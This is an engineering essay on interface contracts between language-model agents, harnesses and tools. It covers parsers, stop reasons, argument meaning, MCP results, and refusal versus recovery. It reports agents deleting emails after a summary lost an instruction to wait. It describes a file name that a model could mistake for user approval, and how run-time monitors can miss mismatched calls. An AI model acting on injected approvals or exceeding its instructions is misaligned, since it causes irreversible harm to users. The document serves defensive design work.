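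The Kimi test would count the call as agreement if the official API had also called a tool, regardless of the path. A conformance test would catch the mismatch only if it ran the tool in a practice project with two build folders and checked which one remained.

ToolContractGate would find the right tool, a valid argument and an expected side effect. It would block the call only if the contract required confirmation and the request explicitly declared that there was no confirmation. Concordat would offer the tool as soon as Ana said "yes". Asking Ana first helps only if the question shows the full path, because "Delete build?" has the same ambiguity as the call.

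A ContrAgent rule could restrict deletions to the website's folder. It would block the call if the monitor resolved the path as the tool does, but would approve it if the monitor resolved the path from the website's folder. The monitor and the tool must therefore use the same parsed call, including any path or default value the software has filled in.

Whether comparing the expressed and executed actions reveals a mismatch depends on the tool's description. If the description specifies that paths start from the current folder but the tool starts them from the project folder, the comparison reveals that the tool executed a different action from the one the call expressed. If the description specifies the project folder, the tool executed the call correctly and the model made the error. If it specifies neither, the call has no agreed meaning to compare the executed action with.

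Syntax checks therefore examine only the string "build". Catching the error requires information from outside the call, such as the folder Ana meant or the rule for completing the path.

### Coverage by type of mismatch

The entries in this table follow from how the methods work, not from an experiment comparing them. "Run-time contract" covers ToolContractGate, ContrAgent and Concordat.

| Mismatch | Constrained decoding | Schema validation | Conformance test | Run-time contract | Comparison of actions |
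|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser misses the call | Prevents it if grammar and parser use the same format | No | Yes, if it happens often enough | Only if a rule requires the missing call | Only with the raw output |
| Undeclared tool or missing required argument | Prevents it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool call labelled as a finished answer | No | No | Yes | Only if a rule requires the missing call | Only with the raw output |
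| Truncated call that software has completed | No | Only if the result breaks the schema | Only if a test reaches the length limit | Only if a rule forbids the result | Only with the raw output |
| Model misreads a role or loses a rule | No | No | Only in tests with long histories | Yes, if a contract contains the rule | No |
| Model and tool interpret an argument differently | Only if the format removes the ambiguity | Only if the format removes the ambiguity | Only if the test runs the tool | Only if a rule covers the final value | Only if the description defines the meaning |
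| Execution path changes the call | No | No | Only if the test runs the tool | No, if the change comes after the check | Yes |

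## What a contract for any model would have to state

Most of these checks depend on information that developers often leave unwritten. Nobody can test a parser against an unpublished format, and comparing an emitted call with the executed action can't show whether they match if no description defines where a path starts. A contract for any model would supply this information. It would have to define what a call means and what the harness does when the meaning is uncertain, but different models could still write calls in different ways.

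### Six requirements

1. A declared call format, with versions. vLLM read none of Qwen2.5-Coder's calls because the documented parser expected tags that the model didn't write, and it lost most of Kimi K2's because of one dropped template option. The contract therefore has to name the model, chat template and parser as a single tested combination. It also has to cover hidden steps, such as the renaming of identifiers in Moonshot's own API.

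2. A complete set of stop reasons, each with a next step. Client libraries have merged pauses, refusals and full context windows into vaguer labels. An unfamiliar label should stop the loop and stay in the log in its original wording. Since some providers label truncated output as finished, the contract also needs a separate sign that each call is complete.

3. Rules for roles and history. A Codex sub-agent took the main agent's history for its own, and agents deleted emails after a summary dropped the instruction to wait. The contract has to state which message carries the operator's rules, whose words a copied history contains, what the model gets back of its earlier reasoning, and which instructions a summary must preserve.

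4. Exact argument semantics. "A string" is not enough for a path, and "a number" is not enough for a scroll distance. The tool's developer has to state the unit, the starting folder, the default for a missing value and whether an edit changes one match or all of them. For a command, this includes the name and version of the shell.

5. Results that separate "done", "not done" and "unknown". A tool can fail after it has acted, so an error message alone doesn't tell the harness whether a retry would repeat the action.

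6. Refusal when any of these is missing. Otherwise software will fill the gap with a guess, as the repair library did when it closed a truncated file and saved it.

### An example contract

This is a short contract for an agent that manages project files, in a simple settings notation:

```yaml
profile:
  requires: [model, chat_template, parser, adapter]  # each with a version
endings:
  answer: return_to_user
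  calls: check_all_then_run
  length_limit: run_nothing
  context_full: run_nothing
  pause: send_back_unchanged
  refused_or_filtered: report
  unrecognised: stop_and_keep_label
history:
  operator_rules: repeat_in_full
  approvals: only_from_user_input
  past_reasoning: as_in_profile
arguments:
  delete_folder.path: full_path, links_not_followed
results:
  done: continue
  not_done: may_retry
  unknown: inspect_before_retry
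if_anything_is_missing: refuse_changes
```

Now Ana asks two agents, one running Qwen3 and one running gpt-oss, to remove the old build files from her website. The two models write the call in different formats. Each has an adapter, a small program that translates between the model's format and the harness's internal one, and both adapters produce the same record:

```json
{
  "tool": "delete_folder",
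  "arguments": {"path": "/home/ana/project/site/build"},
  "ending": "calls",
  "complete": true
}
```

The harness applies its rules to this record, so it needs only one set of checks. If either model writes just `build`, the harness rejects the call and requests a full path.

A harness can detect a missed tool call more reliably with gpt-oss than with Qwen3. gpt-oss ends a call with a stop token that it doesn't use for finished answers, so if that token appears but the parser returns no call, the harness detects the contradiction and stops. Qwen3 uses the same token after calls and answers. Its adapter can check for an opening tag that led to no parsed call, but if the model leaves out the tags, as Qwen2.5-Coder did, the output looks like an ordinary answer. The contract alone can't detect this failure, so someone has to run a conformance test beforehand to find it.

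Next, the connection breaks while the tool is deleting the folder, and the outcome is unknown. The harness checks the disk. If the folder is gone, the deletion is done. If the folder is still there, the first attempt may still be running, so the harness has to wait until the tool confirms that the attempt has ended. An immediate retry could delete a new build that Ana may have created in the meantime.

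The result then enters the history, in the tool role for gpt-oss but inside a user turn for Qwen3. If the result lists a file named "Ana approves deleting all releases", Qwen3 might mistake the file name for her approval and call the tool again. Although the contract can't prevent this misreading, it can prevent the second deletion by requiring the harness to accept approvals only from its own record of what Ana typed.

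### A six-part tuple

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes*, propose a broader contract for companies that run many agents. The harness draws it up for each run:

*C* = ⟨*I*, *O*, *G*, *A*, *B*, *V*⟩

*I* and *O* are the types of the run's inputs and outputs. *G* is the graph of steps that the agent may take, and *A* lists the effects it may have and the evidence it must leave. *B* limits how long the run may take, how much it may cost and where it may execute, and *V* fixes versions, including those of the model and the data.

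The paper's contract covers when one worker, a machine or container that runs a step, can replace another. In its example, a monthly job reads two ledgers and publishes a report. A second worker in the same zone can shorten the queue, but one with a different tokenizer changes the task. The contract therefore pins the model's weights or service revision, its tokenizer, prompt template, decoding settings and numerical precision. The harness rejects any worker that fails a requirement or can't supply evidence for it. If everything matches but the worker has no free capacity, the harness waits.

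A test program varied eight properties of a worker, each either right or wrong, for a total of 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 combinations. It accepted the combination in which all eight were right, deferred the one in which only capacity was lacking, and rejected the other 254. This confirms that the code follows its rule. The program did not verify the workers' reports and ran no live agent. The architecture's main hypothesis, that a company can add capabilities and capacity independently, remains untested.

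The list of pinned items is incomplete as an interface contract because it includes the prompt template but not the tool-call parser. Two workers could match on every item and still read different calls from the same output. The list also doesn't define stop reasons or message roles. The rules for uncertain writes are stricter than most. After a timeout, the harness must ask an authorised source whether the write took effect. If the answer is still unknown, the harness may retry only if the receiving system recognises the repeated operation and carries it out only once across all copies of the service, for as long as retries are possible. Otherwise, the harness holds the operation for someone to reconcile.

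### Checks that held when the model changed

*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) tests whether code can enforce a contract when the model changes. Its agent writes investment briefings about Korean companies. Code selects which approved statements the model may use, adds the source links, and checks that the answer contains no advice to buy or sell and no internal identifiers. If the model's answer is invalid, the agent instead fills a template with the approved statements.

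Three models each ran three times on 30 questions. All 270 runs passed the checks enforced in code, but only 198 passed every check. The failures were in what the models wrote, such as missing references to the selected statements, and some models failed more often than others. The perfect score on the code-enforced checks is partly a result of the design, because code that adds the links itself will pass a check for links with any model.

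A second, more informative experiment used Claude Sonnet 4 throughout and changed only the enforcement, with 120 runs per condition. Thirty of these runs were designed to provoke a violation.

| Enforcement | Violations that reached the reader | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Code checks, with the template as fallback | 0 | 120 |
| The same rules in the prompt only | 30 | 120 |
| Separate filter that can refuse | 0 | 88 |

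The rules in the prompt failed in every provocative run. The filter stopped the violations but refused 28 of those runs outright, along with 4 harmless ones. Code checks avoided these refusals because the template could always supply an acceptable answer. An agent that deletes folders has no such template, so the nearest equivalent when its call is invalid is to report the problem and ask.

### What the harness can observe

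Zhong and Zhu (2026), in *AI Harness*, explain why a missing clause can leave a harness with nothing useful to do. Let *X* be the set of situations that the harness's information leaves open, and *S(x)* the actions that are safe in situation *x*. A harness that must avoid harm in all of them can choose only from the actions they share:

⋂<sub>*x* ∈ *X*</sub> *S(x)*

In one experiment, an agent updates records through one of two servers, A and B, and only one of them is in charge at any time. It is always safe to wait or to send the update to the server in charge. A harness that doesn't know which server is in charge can only be sure that waiting is safe.

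The servers also returned the same acknowledgement whether or not they had saved an update. Repeating a saved update broke the rules, while moving on after an unsaved one left the task incomplete. This is the same problem as the broken connection in Ana's case.

Three model families worked on 30 tasks, and the same recorded proposals went through four versions of the harness, 1,800 runs in all. In 428 of the 450 runs per version, the model's proposals were valid:

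| Version | Rule violations | Completed | Confirmed complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information and control | 0 | 428 | 428 |
| Doesn't know which server is in charge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can send updates only to server A | 0 | 410 | 410 |
| Can't check whether an update was saved | 0 | 410 | None |

In the last row, 410 runs had finished and 18 had not, but the harness couldn't tell which were which. A contract that reports only "request accepted" would leave every harness with the same problem.

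The counts themselves deserve less weight. The second version always waited at its first decision, so its count was bound to be zero. The count of 18 is also hard to reconcile with the full version, where 85 of 1,710 first attempts saved nothing. At that rate, about 78 runs without a check should have missed an update.

Some systems already use more than two outcomes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes HexaAnything, whose verifier has five verdicts: pass, fail, insufficient evidence, blocked and safety stop. "Insufficient evidence" gives the harness a reason to check again, which a plain "fail" doesn't.

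### The Model Context Protocol in its current version

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the closest thing to a widely adopted contract for agents. Its main software libraries get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the 28 July announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But MCP governs only the link between the harness and tools.

The Model Context Protocol now fails closed in several places on that link. Every request carries its protocol version and the client's capabilities, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog. *Streamable HTTP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires a server communicating over HTTP to reject a version it doesn't support and list the ones it does. The server must also reject a request whose headers don't match its body, so a gateway can't approve one tool while the server runs another.

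Each tool has a schema for its input and may have one for its output. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates malformed requests from errors that occur while a tool runs, and advises clients to pass the second kind to the model so it can correct itself. A tool can also pause and request more input. Supabase, a database company, expects to use this to ask the user before running a query that would delete data.

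Even with a schema, the meaning of an argument depends on the tool's description. A schema can require `path` to be a string without specifying which folder it is relative to. Tools can also carry annotations about their behaviour, but clients must not trust these unless they trust the server.

Results remain the weakest part. Every result now has a type, "complete" or "input required", and a tool result can carry an error flag, but neither the type nor the flag has a value for an unknown outcome. An error flag on a payment could mean that the bank refused it, or that the bank accepted it and the confirmation failed.

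A broken connection makes this worse. The previous version let a client reconnect and collect the rest of a response. The new version removes that option and requires the client to issue the call again as a new request with a new identifier. This rule is probably meant to prevent clients from resuming the old request, not to make them retry every payment, but a client that applies it automatically could pay twice. The server must treat the closed connection as a cancellation, but it only "should" stop work as soon as practical, and the payment may have gone through by then.

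A tool's developer can close this gap within the protocol by requiring an operation key as an ordinary argument and ignoring repeat calls with the same key. An optional extension for long tasks also lets the client check a task's status later, if it received the task's identifier before the connection broke.

A missing field doesn't always have to lead to refusal. In MCP, if an older server omits the result type, the client must treat the result as complete. The specification can define what the omission means because older versions had no such field. A harness that assumes "finished" when a provider omits a stop reason has no comparable rule to rely on.

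### What shared model APIs leave open

MCP is also moving further away from the model. It has deprecated Sampling, the feature that let a tool server request text from the client's model, and the changelog advises developers to use the model providers' APIs directly.

Many providers and serving programs imitate OpenAI's Chat Completions format. The format specifies the outer structure of a tool call but not the chat template or the parser behind the API, which is why vLLM could return a well-formed reply with no tool calls in it. The format also lacks labels for progress reports and for some of the ways a reply can end.

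| Requirement | MCP, July 2026 | Chat Completions format |
|---|---|---|
| Call format and versions | Fixed between harness and tool | Outer shape only |
| Stop reasons | Not covered | Partial, and providers use them differently |
| Roles and history | Not covered | Role names, but not how a model ranks them |
| Argument semantics | Types; meaning left to the description | The same |
| Done, not done, unknown | Error flag, no "unknown" | Not covered; the harness reports results as text |
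| Refusal | Required for unsupported versions and mismatched headers | Left to each provider |

An agent that uses both can therefore satisfy two specifications and still lack half of the example contract.

### Native formats against a common one

The most serious objection to a common contract is that models work best with the conventions they learned in training, and the Codex models learned those of a particular harness. A harness designed for every model might suit each one less well than a harness designed for that model.

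The evidence is strong for the low-level format, as Qwen2.5-Coder's lost calls showed, but much weaker for the harness as a whole. Swapping the harness had little effect on task success in Liu and Han's comparison. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the developer's own harness helped DeepSeek but hurt GLM-5.2.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of joint training. A direct test would train one copy of a base model with a single harness and another copy with many, then run both in a familiar and an unfamiliar harness. Until someone does this, the sensible approach is to let each model keep its native format and to standardise what happens after parsing.

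Adapters make that division possible and also reduce the work. If developers connected each of 10 models separately to each of 20 tools, they would maintain 200 connections. With one shared internal form, they need only 30 adapters, 10 for the models and 20 for the tools.

An adapter can introduce mismatches of its own, as when Codex dropped the signatures on Claude's reasoning. A basic test writes an internal call *c* in the model's format and reads it back. If *E* is the function that writes the call and *P* the parser, the result should be the original:

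*P*(*E*(*c*)) = *c*

This test is necessary but easy to pass. The Hermes parser could read back every call written in Hermes format and still miss nearly everything that Qwen2.5-Coder writes. The test set therefore has to include recorded output from the actual model.

In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, Liu recommends designing harnesses so that institutions can switch model providers, and evaluating each model and harness as a pair. An adapter makes it easy to connect a new model, but the operator still has to repeat the safety tests with the new pair, because different models in the same harness differ widely in how much harm they do.

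### Keeping what only some models have

A common contract could also end up covering only the features that all models share. For example, LangChain4j defines five stop reasons, and none corresponds to Claude's pause. Signed reasoning and labels for progress reports could be lost in the same way.

The contract can avoid this by having a small core and declared extensions. Each extension needs a rule for harnesses that don't support it. A harness may ignore a field that only affects display. It must return a field such as signed reasoning unchanged, even if it can't read it. If the model can pause, the harness must either be able to carry out the next step or refuse to run the model. The Model Context Protocol (2026) has a similar arrangement for its clients. Its error codes include one for a request that lacks a required client capability, so a server can refuse the request instead of assuming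 the client has that capability.

Adapters cannot remove some differences between models, such as the lack of a system role in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. If a contract records this, an operator can keep these models away from tasks in which the user and the operator may disagree.

### The cost of refusing

Strict refusal leaves work undone. Ahn and Kim's filter lost 32 of 120 answers, and Zhong and Zhu's harness completed nothing when it lacked one piece of information. A contract can also be stricter than its user wants. *TraceGrant* (2026) compared automatically written contracts for 97 user tasks with human-written ones, and notes that an overly narrow contract mainly reduces usefulness. If refusals become frequent, users may switch off the checks, which is worse than a slightly looser contract.

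The example contract limits this drawback by refusing only changes, so an agent with an incomplete profile can still read files and propose a plan. The refusal should also name the missing item so that the model can supply a full path or the operator can install the right parser.

Refusing a call too late can also cause harm. In the earlier example of the private folder, a harness that runs the first two calls and refuses the third leaves the folder public. The example contract therefore requires the harness to check every call in an output before running any of them. That doesn't help if the calls arrive in separate outputs. A safer tool would create a link that expires on its own.

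### Why recovery is a poor substitute

A harness could instead act on uncertain calls and repair the damage afterwards. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviews public evidence up to November 2026 on how well such repairs work. It covers 26 coding harnesses, 12 runtimes for long-running agents and 12 research systems, and grades the strongest available evidence for each of eight recovery mechanisms in each system.

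It found 128 reports of a mechanism in real use, all from the harnesses and long-running runtimes. The run recovered fully in 19, partially in 54 and not at all in 45; the other 10 were unclear.

| Mechanism | Reports | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved point | 27 | 1 |
| Undoing the agent's changes | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs used to diagnose and repair | 25 | 7 |
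| Retries, validation and sandboxes | 39 | 3 |

These figures are not failure rates, because people file reports when something breaks, and the only operator evidence for 98 of the 128 cases is GitHub issues. Language models did the initial grading, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The review doesn't compare these harnesses with ones that refuse uncertain calls.

An Aider user ran the undo command on a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, a revert removed the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents. Both commands evidently acted on a different set of changes from the one the user had in mind, so a contract needs to state exactly which changes an undo command reverses, just as it needs to state exactly what a delete command removes.

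Local undo can't reverse a payment or an email. Some research systems instead use compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund. Three of the 12 research systems tested it on benchmarks, but none of the 38 harnesses and runtimes offers it for an agent's outside actions. Recovery can also damage a run that was going well. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) treats the same recovery step as a possible rescue or disruption, depending on when the harness applies it.

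Logs performed best in the review, with no outright failures. A log doesn't restore anything, but it lets the operator find out what happened. A harness needs the same information to change an action's status from "unknown" to "done" or "not done". The evidence supports refusing uncertain changes that are hard to undo and keeping a full log of everything else.

### Who would publish, test and enforce each clause

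No single party knows enough to write the whole contract. The model's developer knows the training format, while only the tool's developer knows what an argument does.

| Clause | Publishes | Tests | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call format and versions | Model developer | Whoever serves the model, before each update | Harness, by refusing untested combinations |
| Stop reasons | API provider | Harness developer, with forced truncations and refusals | Harness |
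| Roles and history | Model developer; harness developer for added conventions | Harness developer, with long and summarised histories | Harness, for approvals and stored rules |
| Argument semantics | Tool developer | Tool developer, on practice data | Tool and harness |
| Results | Tool developer | Tool developer, by cutting the connection during a write | Tool and harness |
| Refusal | Harness developer | Operator, with deliberately broken input | Code outside the model |

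There must also be a way to withdraw a published contract. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes a registry where people can add contracts but can't alter old ones. Each contract's identifier is a fingerprint of its content, and a separate log records revocations. If someone discovers that a parser drops calls, its contract becomes invalid for new actions, but the record still shows which contract governed earlier actions.

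*Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that an agent's work can take any shape, so developers write the checks for it by hand and have to measure how well those checks perform. Ahn and Kim did this by breaking one part of a valid answer at a time, and each of the seven faults triggered only the right check. Testers also have to keep the harness from hiding a weak contract. In the experiments of *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), the harness may apply only the protections that the interface under test exposes, even if it could apply more.

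MCP already grades its libraries by conformance. Its Ruby library recently reached a 100 percent pass rate, according to Model Context Protocol's *5 posts tagged release* (2026). But Sun and colleagues found that a library can pass the official tests without enforcing every rule.

A company that sells both a model and a harness has little incentive to publish a contract that makes the model easier to use with other harnesses. Buyers could change this, and Liu recommends that public institutions make replaceable components and clear documentation a condition of purchase. Liu also recommends that regulators require stronger assurance for riskier uses.

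A contract is harder to enforce for closed models because an outside harness can't inspect the weights, template or parser behind an API. The provider can report a service revision, but the customer can't verify that nothing else has changed. Regular conformance tests would reveal some unannounced changes, though only after the provider has made them.
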